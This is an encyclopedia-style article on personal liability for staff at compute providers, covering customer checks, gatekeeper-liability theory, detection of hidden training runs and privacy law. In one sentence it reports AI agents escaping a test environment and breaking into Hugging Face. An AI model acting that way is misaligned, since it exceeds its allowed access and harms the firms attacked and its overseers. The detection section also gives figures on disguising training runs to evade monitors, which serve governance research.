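# Personal liability for individuals at compute and cloud providers that enable AI misuse

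## Compute providers, customer checks and the case for punishing individuals

Personal liability at compute providers is a proposed way to enforce rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Compute providers rent out the computing power on which other organisations train and run AI models. Under the proposal, they would have to find out who their customers are and what they want the computing power for. If a provider failed to do so, particular members of its staff could be fined, barred from working in the industry or imprisoned. Researchers worked out the customer checks in 2023 and 2024, with penalties for companies in mind. The calls for prison terms arose separately, mostly from politicians and lawyers worried about the firms that build AI models, and concern compute providers only marginally.

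### Who rents out computing power

Compute means the processing power that AI needs, and the chips and data centres that supply it. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its output fits a vast body of example data. This takes thousands of specialised chips, which work best in one large cluster with fast links between them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, reported that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, far faster than the amount of compute a dollar buys. They cited an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Running a finished model, called inference, also takes a great deal of compute when it has millions of users.

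Few organisations can afford to build the data centres this requires, so most rent. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists the largest operators, or "hyperscalers", including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle in the United States, and Alibaba and Tencent in China. Leading AI developers tend to own data centres or partner closely with a hyperscaler. Smaller providers include specialist firms that rent out little except AI chips, and resellers, which lease capacity in bulk and sublet it.

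It can be hard to tell who is really using a smaller provider's chips. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. It is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China in breach of US export controls, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). In November 2026 the US government began to require overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users.

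### The check on the customer

Egan and Heim addressed their scheme to the US government and modelled it on the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that banks carry out. They adapted an existing idea to large AI training runs. Microsoft's Brad Smith had already called for similar checks, and a 2021 executive order against hacking had told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies record the identity of people opening accounts.

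Under the scheme, the government would set a threshold for the total number of arithmetic operations, and the full checks would apply only to customers whose projects reach it. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, which would have covered a handful of developers in 2023, and revising the figure as training methods changed. A provider can estimate a customer's total without looking at the customer's data. It bills by the chip-hour, so it knows how many chips the customer used and for how long, and multiplying these by the speed of each chip gives the maximum number of operations. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second can perform about 8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

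A customer approaching the threshold would have to prove its identity. The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and list of directors, along with the personal details of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who substantially controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would check this information against government registries. The customer would also outline what it wanted the compute for, and the provider would look into any plans to sublet it.

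Checks would continue after the contract was signed. Egan and Heim proposed warning customers whose use grows gradually when they reach, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. The provider would also watch for use that does not fit the stated purpose, such as a pattern that looks like training from a customer that said it would run an existing model. Providers would have to share information, since a customer could split one project among several of them. Bank customers split up their cash in the same way when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Antitrust law may restrict this sharing, and Egan and Heim wanted official guidance on what competitors could tell each other.

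The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and the provider would have to notify it of any customer who matched one. Possible warning signs include appearing on a sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern, unclear sources of money, and requests for far more compute than the most advanced models normally need. The provider would keep records of both accepted and refused orders.

Egan and Heim thought enforcement would be the hardest part, because a new government office would know much less than the companies it supervised. They proposed rewards for whistleblowers, a power to order a provider to pause or end service to a customer, and "non-trivial penalties" for deliberate failures. To support the penalties, they cited banking. For more than a decade, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties, and banks largely neglected them. In 1985 the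 Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, and reporting across the sector then rose sharply.

All the penalties in this scheme fall on the provider as a company. The Bank of Boston case is weak evidence against also punishing individuals, since a modest fine on one firm seems to have led many others to file more reports. But the case only compares some enforcement with none, and filing reports is probably the easiest part of compliance to improve. Customers also became more evasive after 1985.

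### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues widened the idea a year later. They argued that compute providers should have legal obligations as well as ethical responsibilities, and they described four roles providers could play in regulation.

As a *securer*, the provider protects its buildings, networks and machines so that nobody steals a customer's model or disrupts a service many people depend on. As a *record keeper*, it logs who used how much compute, so investigators can trace a harmful system to a real company after an incident. As a *verifier*, it checks that customers are who they claim to be and that their activity matches what they have declared. For instance, it might withhold chips for a very large training run until the customer proves it has notified the government. As an *enforcer*, it slows, limits or cuts off customers that break the rules, acting on its own findings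 or on information from the authorities.

The four roles differ in how easily an individual could be held liable. A missing record is easy to prove and to trace to somebody's job. Verification takes judgement, so people will argue afterwards about what a reasonable employee would have asked. A decision to keep a large paying customer connected despite a warning will usually have gone up to management, even if someone else signed the form. Heim and colleagues did not discuss these differences. They proposed the four roles to start a debate, and the duties they had in mind belong to firms. They did insist that an AI company with its own data centres should not escape these duties by calling its use internal. At such a company, the employee who approves an order and the customer who places it work for the same firm.

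### Two kinds of harm, seen from the data centre

AI misuse is using an AI system to cause serious harm, such as by having a model plan and run a cyberattack. Dangerous AI development is training or altering a powerful model illegally or without the safeguards the law requires. A provider is much better placed to notice dangerous development than misuse.

An attacker may need a few chips for an afternoon, and the order looks like thousands of others. A large training run takes thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Egan and Heim expected a customer ordering one to spend tens of millions of dollars and negotiate with a sales team, so people at the provider would know about the order before the run began. They therefore limited their scheme to the development of models. They acknowledged that some less advanced models, which need little compute, already raise concerns about chemical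 and biological weapons, but thought a compute threshold low enough to cover them would produce too much information to be useful. Punishing an employee because a customer misused a model would therefore often mean punishing them for missing something the scheme was not designed to detect.

### The reseller order

In a hypothetical case, a newly formed reseller asks a mid-sized compute provider for enough chips to train a large model and hides who will really use them. The account manager who brought in the reseller stands to earn a $60,000 commission. A compliance officer must sign the contract before it takes effect. The chief executive has never heard of the reseller but sets the sales targets that the account manager is trying to meet.

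Under Egan and Heim's checks, this order should raise concerns. A new company has little registry history, the source of its money may be unclear, and the provider should ask who will use the capacity after the reseller sublets it. Whether anyone asks depends on three people. The account manager has talked to the customer and may have noticed evasive answers, but earns nothing if the deal collapses. The compliance officer can refuse the order and gains nothing from the sale, but mainly sees documents that others pass on. The chief executive decides how many compliance officers there are, how long they have for each order and what happens to those who repeatedly refuse.

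Fines, trade bans and prison also affect individuals differently. A fine is the mildest sanction and the easiest to pass on, because an employer may reimburse it unless the law forbids that. If the account manager's fine is less than $60,000, the deal is profitable even if detection is certain. A ban from the trade takes away future earnings, and an employer cannot serve it for an employee. It would be a heavy penalty for a 35-year-old compliance officer but would hardly affect a chief executive about to retire. Prison is the only sanction that nobody can reimburse, but it normally requires a criminal trial and the strictest standard of proof, so prosecutors could use it in fewer cases.

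### Why supporters want to reach the person

Supporters argue that a company treats a fine as a cost. Suppose the reseller order would bring the provider $8 million in profit, and the fine for skipping the checks is $20 million. That is the maximum per violation in the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill directed at developers of the most advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. If the authorities detect one such failure in ten, the fine costs $2 million on average and the order is still worth taking. The fine would have to exceed $80 million to make the order unprofitable on average, and a mid-sized provider might go bankrupt before it paid that much. Shareholders and creditors would bear the loss, while the people who pushed the order through kept their commissions and bonuses.

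Companies cannot budget for prison sentences in this way. A chief executive cannot spread a two-year sentence over a thousand contracts, and most people would not accept even a small chance of prison to meet a sales target. The threat may also make it easier for honest employees to object. A compliance officer who tells the boss "I could go to jail for signing this" has an argument that is hard to override for the sake of a quarterly target, and a boss who could also go to jail would probably agree quickly.

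Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that damages only move money between two parties, and that the injured party sometimes has reasons not to seek them. Slabe wrote after AI agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Instead of suing, Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which was the sensible choice for a smaller firm in the same business. A criminal conviction publicly condemns the conduct, and a court can order reforms along with it. Firms that depend on one of the big clouds could well be similarly reluctant to sue.

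### Who has called for it

Most people who have made this argument for AI have applied it to developers, and several would punish the company but not its staff. Slabe, for example, proposes an offence that would convict a company whose AI system caused serious harm, unless the company proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe expects the offence to affect "officers whose careers and reputations are on the line", and cites Australia's workplace manslaughter laws as a precedent. Slabe helped to bring in those laws, under which officers face up to 25 years in prison when negligence kills a worker. The proposed offence applies to whoever "developed and deployed" the system, so it would not cover a firm that only rented out the chips.

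*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill that Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar unveiled in September 2026, contains the harshest penalties for individuals. Anyone who tried to violate or circumvent the bill's ban on superintelligent AI, or its pause on advanced development, could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The main duties, such as submitting plans before development begins, fall on AI firms, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But "circumvent" is broad enough that it might cover an account manager who knowingly helped a hidden developer get around the ban. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

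Senator Josh Hawley has backed several measures of this kind. One, from October 2025, would impose criminal and civil penalties on companies whose chatbots harm children (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*). Another, introduced with Senator Chris Murphy a year later, would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

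Hawley's 2025 bill to separate American AI from China's comes closest to covering compute providers. It would ban the import and export of AI products between the two countries, and CoinGeek reported that offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill's text covers cloud-computing services for AI, so a salesperson who knowingly rented such a service to a Chinese buyer could plausibly be prosecuted. But it targets trade with China, so it would not cover sales to a domestic customer with a dangerous project.

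Other proposals apply only to companies. Florida's attorney general wants criminal penalties for businesses that own, control or distribute an AI system involved in a crime. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) lists the penalties as fines, restitution and court-ordered monitoring. The model law in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers of the most advanced models liable without proof of fault (strict liability).

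Legislators writing specifically about cloud companies have sometimes favored voluntary measures. The Cloud Security Act, a bipartisan House bill covered in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Lawyers have given these firms little attention. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioners' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, sorts the people and firms at risk into users, creators, operators and integrators, with no category for the company that supplies the chips.

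The case for punishing developers applies only partly to compute providers. Slabe would make the developer prove its precautions because it holds the evidence about them. In the reseller order, the hidden user has the evidence about the model, and the provider has only the evidence of its own check: what its staff asked, what the reseller answered and who signed. A penalty on the account manager or the compliance officer would have to be based on that check, whatever the model later did, and would punish them for failing to stop somebody else's wrongdoing. Lawyers call such a third party a gatekeeper.

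## When it makes sense to penalise a third party

Reinier Kraakman, who coined the term "gatekeeper liability", defined it in *Gatekeepers* (1986) as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoers. For example, an accountant can refuse to approve a client's accounts, and a lawyer can refuse to draw up the documents for a dubious sale. Unlike a whistleblower, who tells someone else about the misconduct, a gatekeeper withholds something the wrongdoer needs. Kraakman saw this liability as a supplement to punishing the wrongdoer directly.

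The case for involving third parties rests on cost. In the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, offenders compare their gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. A government that followed this model strictly would catch very few offenders and fine them enormous sums, because fines are cheap to impose and detection is expensive. *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior* (Huang, 2023) explains why this fails. Offenders cannot pay fines larger than their wealth, and prison is expensive. If the penalty for a small fraud is already enormous, a fraudster also has no reason to avoid committing a larger one. The state therefore has to catch more offenders, and it may be cheaper to make third parties who already deal with them do part of that work.

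### Kraakman's four tests

Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability was likely to succeed only where four conditions held. The first is that the misconduct is serious and the state cannot realistically punish the wrongdoer enough to deter it. Securities fraud often meets this condition. When a company's false accounts come to light, its share price collapses and much of its wealth disappears, so the investors it deceived may find little left to claim, though its auditor usually still has money.

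Liability is also unnecessary if the gatekeeper would act anyway, so the second condition is that its private reasons for stopping the wrong are missing or too weak. Auditors are the standard example. Investors pay more for a company's shares when they trust its auditor, so an auditor with a good reputation can charge more and has a motive to protect it. Choi (1998), in *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers*, argued that contracts alone often give firms that certify quality enough reason to screen well, although markets can fail. Partnoy (2001), in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, was less confident. An economically rational auditor will weigh the short-term gains from approving bad accounts against the long-term damage to its reputation, and sometimes the gains will be larger.

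Auditors' fees suggest why a third party might fail to stop a client's wrongdoing. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) cited a study of 1,240 American companies in which the average audit fee was $1.3 million a year and the average consulting fee $3.2 million. An auditor that also sold consulting to the same client would risk both fees by refusing to approve the accounts. The problem extends beyond auditors. Eckstein and Shapira (2024) found that the outside advisers who help companies obey the law are rarely accountable when compliance fails.

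Huang reverses this condition, saying a good gatekeeper should already have a motive to act because the state then spends less on policing it. The two versions are compatible, since a gatekeeper can have enough motive to be cheaper to police but not enough to make a penalty unnecessary.

The third condition is that the gatekeeper can and will stop the wrong reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else it could go. An airline that checks travel documents on a route with no other carrier meets this condition fairly well, since a passenger it turns away cannot fly with someone else. A large bank may not meet it, because a money launderer it refuses can try a smaller money-transfer business. If each auditor in a market catches three fraudsters in four and does not know whom the others have refused, a fraudster who can approach five of them in turn has a 76% chance of getting past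 at least one.

Gatekeepers may try to push wrongdoers onto each other. If one auditor tightens its checks, fraudulent clients move to its rival, which must tighten its own checks or carry all the liability. Huang gives an example where both auditors end up with thorough checks, even though lighter ones would be better for society.

The third party's bargaining power also matters. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes a 2012 order in which the US Federal Trade Commission made Facebook hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, and Facebook could then hire a different auditor. Van Loo contrasts this with rules that make a large company police the businesses that depend on it. For example, US regulators have required BP to audit the operators of offshore oil platforms. An operator that loses a customer of BP's size may not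 find a comparable one.

Finally, legal rules must be able to make the gatekeeper detect the wrong at reasonable cost. An auditor already reads a company's books before the company sells shares, so the auditor can often spot a false entry more cheaply than an investigator can after the company collapses. But some frauds defeat ordinary checks. Prosecutors alleged that managers at the American food company Aurora Foods disabled their auditors' accounting software and kept a second set of books. Partnoy thought that any gatekeeper would have had to spend a great deal to uncover this, with little benefit to society.

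Employers who must check their workers' immigration status may prefer not to know it, so the state has to watch the employers as well as the workers. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers* (Manns, 2006) called American efforts to enlist employers a chronic failure, and proposed rewarding informants, private litigants and even the wrongdoers for exposing gatekeepers that neglect their duties. This might work, but it adds another layer of enforcement to a policy that was attractive mainly because it reduced the need for enforcement.

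### Who leaves when the price goes up

Liability can meet all four conditions and still do harm by raising prices. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, pointed out that a gatekeeper will charge more to cover its expected liability. The higher price may drive away honest clients and leave the dishonest ones.

Suppose a firm sells a service to 100 clients for $1,000 each, which is what it costs to serve each one. Ninety-five are honest, and the service is worth $1,300 to each of them. The other five want it for fraud, and each expects to make $20,000. The firm cannot tell the two groups apart.

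1. A new law makes the firm pay $10,000 for every fraud a client commits with its help. It expects five frauds, so it expects to pay $50,000.
2. Spread over 100 clients, this adds $500 to the price, which rises to $1,500.
3. The honest clients would now pay more than the service is worth to them, so they leave.
4. Only the five fraudsters remain, and the firm must charge each of them $11,000 to break even. Each still makes $9,000.

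The firm now serves only fraudsters, and the law has not prevented a single fraud.

This result assumes that the firm cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones, that the dishonest ones gain more from the service, and that the firm cannot easily recover its losses from a fraudster afterwards. It also depends on how much honest clients value the service. If it were worth $2,000 to them, they would stay, and each would pay $500 more because of other people's crimes.

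Hamdani recognised that liability also has an opposing effect, because it gives the firm a reason to check its clients. If the firm in the example could turn away four of the five fraudsters by spending $100 to check each applicant, it would break even at a price of about $1,208. The honest clients would stay, and one fraud would occur instead of five. The effect of the law therefore depends heavily on how cheaply and accurately the gatekeeper can tell honest clients from fraudsters. Hamdani's argument is theoretical, and the case in which all honest clients leave is its extreme.

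Huang asked what happens if clients can choose how closely the gatekeeper examines them. In Huang's example, an auditor has two clients that want to sell shares to the public. The honest client would gain $500, while the fraudulent one would gain $1,000 and do $800 of harm, for which the auditor is liable. A light check costs the auditor $50 and the client $60, and catches half of all frauds. A thorough check costs each of them $110 and catches three-quarters of frauds. The auditor sets its price to cover the cost of the check and the average expected liability.

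| | No check | Light check | Thorough check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's price | $400 | $250 | $210 |
| Honest client's net gain | $100 | $190 | $180 |
| Fraudulent client's expected net gain | $600 | $190 | –$70 |

The honest client chooses the light check, and the fraudulent one pays to avoid any check. Huang, who leaves out the fraudster's gains, calculates that society loses $410, compared with $120 if the auditor gives both clients the light check. Raising the auditor's liability to 20% above the actual harm makes the outcome worse, because the honest client then prefers the thorough check and the fraudulent one still pays to avoid any check.

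One weakness of the example is that the $400 price is an average over both clients, and an auditor would probably become suspicious of a company that paid extra to go unexamined. But the example still shows why a higher penalty will not necessarily lead to closer scrutiny of the right people.

### Strict liability or fault

Legislators must also decide what makes a gatekeeper liable. Under a fault-based rule, it pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. The law can also penalise a gatekeeper for skipping a required step even if no harm follows, as it does with banks that fail to verify a customer's identity.

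Hamdani's reasoning favours fault-based liability, because a gatekeeper that has taken the required care owes nothing and so has much less liability to add to its prices. Partnoy wanted strict liability, because a defence based on careful conduct encourages gatekeepers to spend heavily on evidence of care, and both sides then spend more arguing about it in court. Partnoy's 2001 proposal would remove that defence for auditors, investment banks and law firms that worked on a share sale. Each would agree in advance to pay a published percentage of whatever the issuer, the company selling the shares, had to pay for fraud. Partnoy's example was ten percent, with a legal minimum of perhaps one to five percent.

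John Coffee, another American law professor, also supported strict liability for gatekeepers other than lawyers, but proposed a different limit in 2004. An auditor would insure investors against fraud up to, for example, ten times the highest annual revenue it had recently received from the client. Coffee feared that liability for a percentage of the losses could ruin an auditor, since ten percent of a $50 billion fall in a company's value would be $5 billion. Coffee also doubted that the four dominant accounting firms would compete to offer more than the minimum percentage, or that investors would pay attention to the figure during a stock market bubble.

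Partnoy replied that a cap based on revenue ignores the size of the fraud. An auditor with a $1.3 million fee would owe up to $13 million whether its client had done $100 of harm or $100 million, so it would take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. If it instead owed ten percent of the harm, it would owe $10 in the first case and $10 million in the second. Under a revenue cap, gatekeepers would also argue about what counts as revenue.

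Partnoy thought the fear of ruin was exaggerated, since a company's market value usually falls by much more than it pays in damages. The average settlement in American securities class actions was between about $15 million and $24 million in each year from 2000 to 2002, excluding a $3.5 billion settlement over fraud at Cendant. Ten percent of even the Cendant settlement would have been $350 million.

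Partnoy's argument about incentives is convincing, but it relies on averages, so it does not fully answer Coffee's worry about rare and enormous losses. Both agreed that unlimited strict liability would go too far. Partnoy called it "draconian" and expected it to make gatekeeping unprofitable. Their limited versions treat the gatekeeper as an insurer that can spread its losses over many clients, which an individual employee cannot do.

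### Refusing a client and reporting one

The law can require a gatekeeper to turn a wrongdoer away, or only to report the wrongdoer to the authorities. In *Collaborative Gatekeepers* (2016), Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels proposed that lawyers, accountants and investment banks should report any client they suspected of wrongdoing, without having to do anything else to stop the client. They drew on anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, under which banks report suspicious transactions. Existing liability would remain, but a gatekeeper that reported and continued to act in good faith would be immune from legal action arising from the information it gave.

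In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch saw advantages in requiring gatekeepers to report their suspicions to a regulator. Because suspicion alone would trigger the duty, a gatekeeper could less easily escape it by avoiding proof. It would also have to report early, before it became too attached to the client. And since several gatekeepers usually work on a large deal, one regulator could combine what each had noticed.

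Tuch's objection concerned the immunity. An underwriter, an investment bank that sells a company's new shares and must investigate the company first, might suspect fraud and report it. If the immunity is narrow, the underwriter must still complete its investigation to protect itself from investors' lawsuits. It may even have to investigate more deeply, since its report shows that it had seen warning signs. Reporting therefore adds to its work. If the immunity is broad, the report protects the underwriter from those lawsuits, and it has less reason to keep investigating. Legislators would have to find a version between the two that preserved the incentives both to report and to investigate.

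Tuch also thought that gatekeeper liability in general was hard, and perhaps impossible, to justify to sceptical policymakers. Its supporters have to show that adding it to penalties on the offending company and its staff deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, which depends on many conditions that are difficult to establish. Even so, Tuch supported the reporting proposal. He suggested extending it so that gatekeepers working on the same deal would also share their concerns with one another, because a gatekeeper may not become suspicious until it learns what the others know.

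A duty to refuse and a duty to report also respond differently to changes in the penalty for the wrongdoer. Huang's model shows that heavier penalties can weaken a gatekeeper's reasons to refuse anyone. Suppose the authorities catch 20% of wrongdoers and imprison them for two years, then save money by catching only 10% and doubling the sentence to four years. On average, a wrongdoer still faces 0.4 years in prison. But suppose the authorities discover a gatekeeper's failure only when they catch the wrongdoer it let through, and fine the gatekeeper $1 million each time. Its expected fine for each wrongdoer it lets through falls from $200,000 to $100,000, so it has less reason to spend money on checks. The longer sentence doesn't offset this, because a wrongdoer whom the gatekeeper turns away never completes the crime and goes unpunished.

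For a gatekeeper that reports, the expected fine also halves, but its reports deter wrongdoers more. A report that guarantees the authorities catch the wrongdoer used to add 1.6 years to the expected sentence and now adds 3.6. Wrongdoers therefore have more reason to avoid that gatekeeper, which reduces its risk of liability. The gatekeeper could do either more checking or less, depending on which effect is stronger.

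This finding depends on the model's assumptions. If the authorities lengthened sentences without catching fewer people, the gatekeeper's risk would not fall in the same way, although there might be fewer wrongdoers. If they also punished failed attempts, wrongdoers would risk punishment even when the gatekeeper refused them. And if the law penalised the gatekeeper for skipping a required check, its risk would depend much less on how many wrongdoers the authorities caught and more on how often inspectors looked at its records.

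In practice, a duty only to report clients can lead a gatekeeper to refuse them instead. If reports are expensive to prepare and the penalty for missing one is severe, the gatekeeper may find it cheaper to drop any client who might need reporting.

### The tests for compute providers

Anyone who wants to penalise compute providers or their staff for what customers do has to answer six questions. The first four are Kraakman's tests, and the last two come from later debates about prices and reporting.

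1. Is the harm serious, and are the penalties that the authorities can realistically impose on the customer too weak to deter it?
2. Are the provider's own reasons for stopping the customer missing or too weak?
3. If the provider refuses, does the project stop, or can the customer get what it needs elsewhere?
4. Can a legal rule make the provider detect the wrong at reasonable cost?
5. Can the provider tell honest customers from dishonest ones well enough that the honest ones will not bear most of the cost?
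6. Should the law require the provider to refuse the customer, report it or both, and how far should a report protect whoever makes it?

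## What a compute provider can see and stop

Two of these questions depend on facts about data centres: whether a provider can detect the wrong at reasonable cost, and whether its refusal stops the project. The answers differ for large and small orders, but in either case the provider can rarely read the customer's files.

### From sign-up to the running job

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six companies about their records. At sign-up, a provider typically collects names, phone numbers, payment details and tax identifiers, and it logs the internet addresses the customer connects from. A customer can falsify much of this. Banks face the same problem and apply "enhanced due diligence" to risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns the company. Heim and colleagues thought compute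 providers might need similar measures, and that these would be practical because so few customers order enough chips to train a leading model. In the reseller order, an ordinary check would find a real company with a real bank account, so only enhanced due diligence would have much chance of identifying the hidden user.

A provider can learn some things only from its customer. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule under which American providers would identify foreign customers and report when those customers train large AI models. The reports would cover the size and dates of the training run and the customer's security practices. Allison and Triolo (2024) pointed out in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that providers can see heavy use of their own machines, but would probably have to take the customer's word on how it tested its model or whether hackers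 had ever broken in.

Allocation records are far harder to falsify, because the provider creates them, and they also show how it linked the chips. Suppose the reseller wants 10,000 chips for 90 days, as in the earlier calculation, which gave a maximum of about 8 × 10^25 operations. Real training runs fall well short of top speed, and at the 34% of top speed that Heim and colleagues assumed, the total would be about 2.6 × 10^25. That is similar to the scale of GPT-4, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power. But the calculation gives only the size of the order, and the same chips could run a popular chatbot or hundreds of small experiments.

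Orders of this size are also becoming less conspicuous. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs of that size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took, so one run would take up less than 2% of the site. It would still be an unusually large contract for the mid-sized provider in the reseller order.

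Once the chips are running, the provider monitors power, network traffic and chip activity to find faults. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to stand out in these readings because they keep tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. If the reseller told the account manager that it would sublet the chips to a few hundred small firms, but all 10,000 chips exchange data with one another day and night, that claim is almost certainly false. The provider can discover this without opening any of the customer's files.

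### Telling training from other work

A provider with many customers would want to automate this comparison. Heim and colleagues cited earlier classifiers that identified types of AI work with 95% accuracy, but warned that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves. They also warned that a 5% error rate might still be too high when each error could mean a report to a regulator.

Researchers published better results in 2026. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) sampled nine readings that Nvidia chips report, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They ran 162 different jobs 1,404 times on nine chip models and trained a classifier to distinguish AI training jobs from all others. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables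 of a single chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly released language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a power meter on the whole building would be enough to detect AI training. Training alternates between heavy computing and communication about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. The study used simulated recordings because it had none from a real data centre.

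All three teams also tested attempts to disguise training as something else.

| Study | Undisguised work | Disguised training | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy; 3% of other work mistaken for training | 95% accuracy on average for disguises new to the classifier; 43–87% detected when the evader knew how the classifier worked | No machine had more than eight chips; the readings must be genuine |
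| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One chip; someone must have physical access to it |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of runs detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | 87% detected within a day for the most effective disguise | Simulated data; other regular work can look like training |

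Disguising training was unreliable and also made it less efficient. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by between 28% and 69%. In a small-scale test by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguises that worked best against their detector required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. A company paying tens of millions of dollars for a training run would hesitate to double that cost, though a government might not. The provider would have a financial interest in the disguise, since it would be paid for the extra chip-hours.

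Which of these methods is useful depends on who controls the machine. A provider that controls the underlying software can trust the chips' own readings when it monitors a customer, but a regulator monitoring the provider would need tamper-proof hardware or an outside meter, because the provider could send false readings. This matters most for AI companies that run their own data centres. The readings could also be evidence of what staff did. If the software flagged the reseller's job in the first week and the compliance officer closed the alert, there would be a record of both.

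The results come from small machines and a simulation, so they do not show how well a classifier would work on the mix of jobs at a real provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training and running a model may become harder to tell apart as their technical designs converge.

### Files the provider cannot read

A provider that has identified a large training run still doesn't know what the model is for. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, reviewed the protections that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer their cloud customers. All three encrypt stored data, let customers keep their data out of the provider's reach, and offer "confidential computing", which processes data inside a protected part of the hardware that the provider's own staff cannot see into. Contracts also limit access. Amazon, for instance, promises not to access customers' content without their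 consent unless the law requires it.

These protections limit what a provider could check under a law on dangerous development. It could confirm that a run is large and ask for proof that the customer has notified the government, but it could not confirm which data the customer used or whether the customer carried out a required safety test. Heim and colleagues considered routine access to customers' code and data unacceptable. They hoped that confidential computing would eventually let customers prove a single fact, such as the result of a safety test, without revealing anything else. Nobody had shown that this worked at commercial scale.

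A provider can easily close an account, and often does. The same barrier makes it harder to shut down one dangerous model while leaving the customer's other work running, because the provider would need to know which model was the dangerous one.

### When a provider searches on the government's behalf

A U.S. law ordering providers to search customers' files would face constitutional challenges. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict a company that searches for its own reasons. If a company searches mainly to help the government, however, courts may treat it as a government agent, and the Fourth Amendment then applies to its searches.

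Federal appeals courts use different tests to decide whether a private company acted as a government agent. Lu drew on cases in which technology companies had found images of child sexual abuse in users' accounts. In *United States v. Bebris*, the court accepted Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose for monitoring its platform. In *United States v. Miller*, the court held that Google was not a government agent because the law required it to report any such images it found but not to search for them.

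Lu thought the Commerce Department's proposed rule would hold up because providers had to report only the training runs they knew about. A duty to inspect training data would be harder to defend. Providers have no history of doing this for business reasons, and they have designed their services to prevent it.

Lu does not discuss penalties for individuals, but they would probably make it even harder for a provider to show that it searched for its own reasons, since its employees could go to prison for failing to search. If a court decided that the provider had acted for the government, the customer could ask to have the evidence excluded from trial.

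Usage records have much less protection. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the telephone company. Lu expected courts to take a similar view of the number of chips a customer rents and the hours it uses them. Encrypted files would probably keep their protection, but courts have not settled the question. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption alone does not create a right to privacy. Courts also disagree about whether customers give up their rights by accepting a provider's terms of service.

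Appeals courts have disagreed about whether officials may open a file without a warrant when software flagged it and no employee reviewed it. A provider that wants its reports to be usable therefore has a reason to have an employee review each alert. That employee then has personal knowledge of the problem, which could make them easier to prosecute if the provider does nothing.

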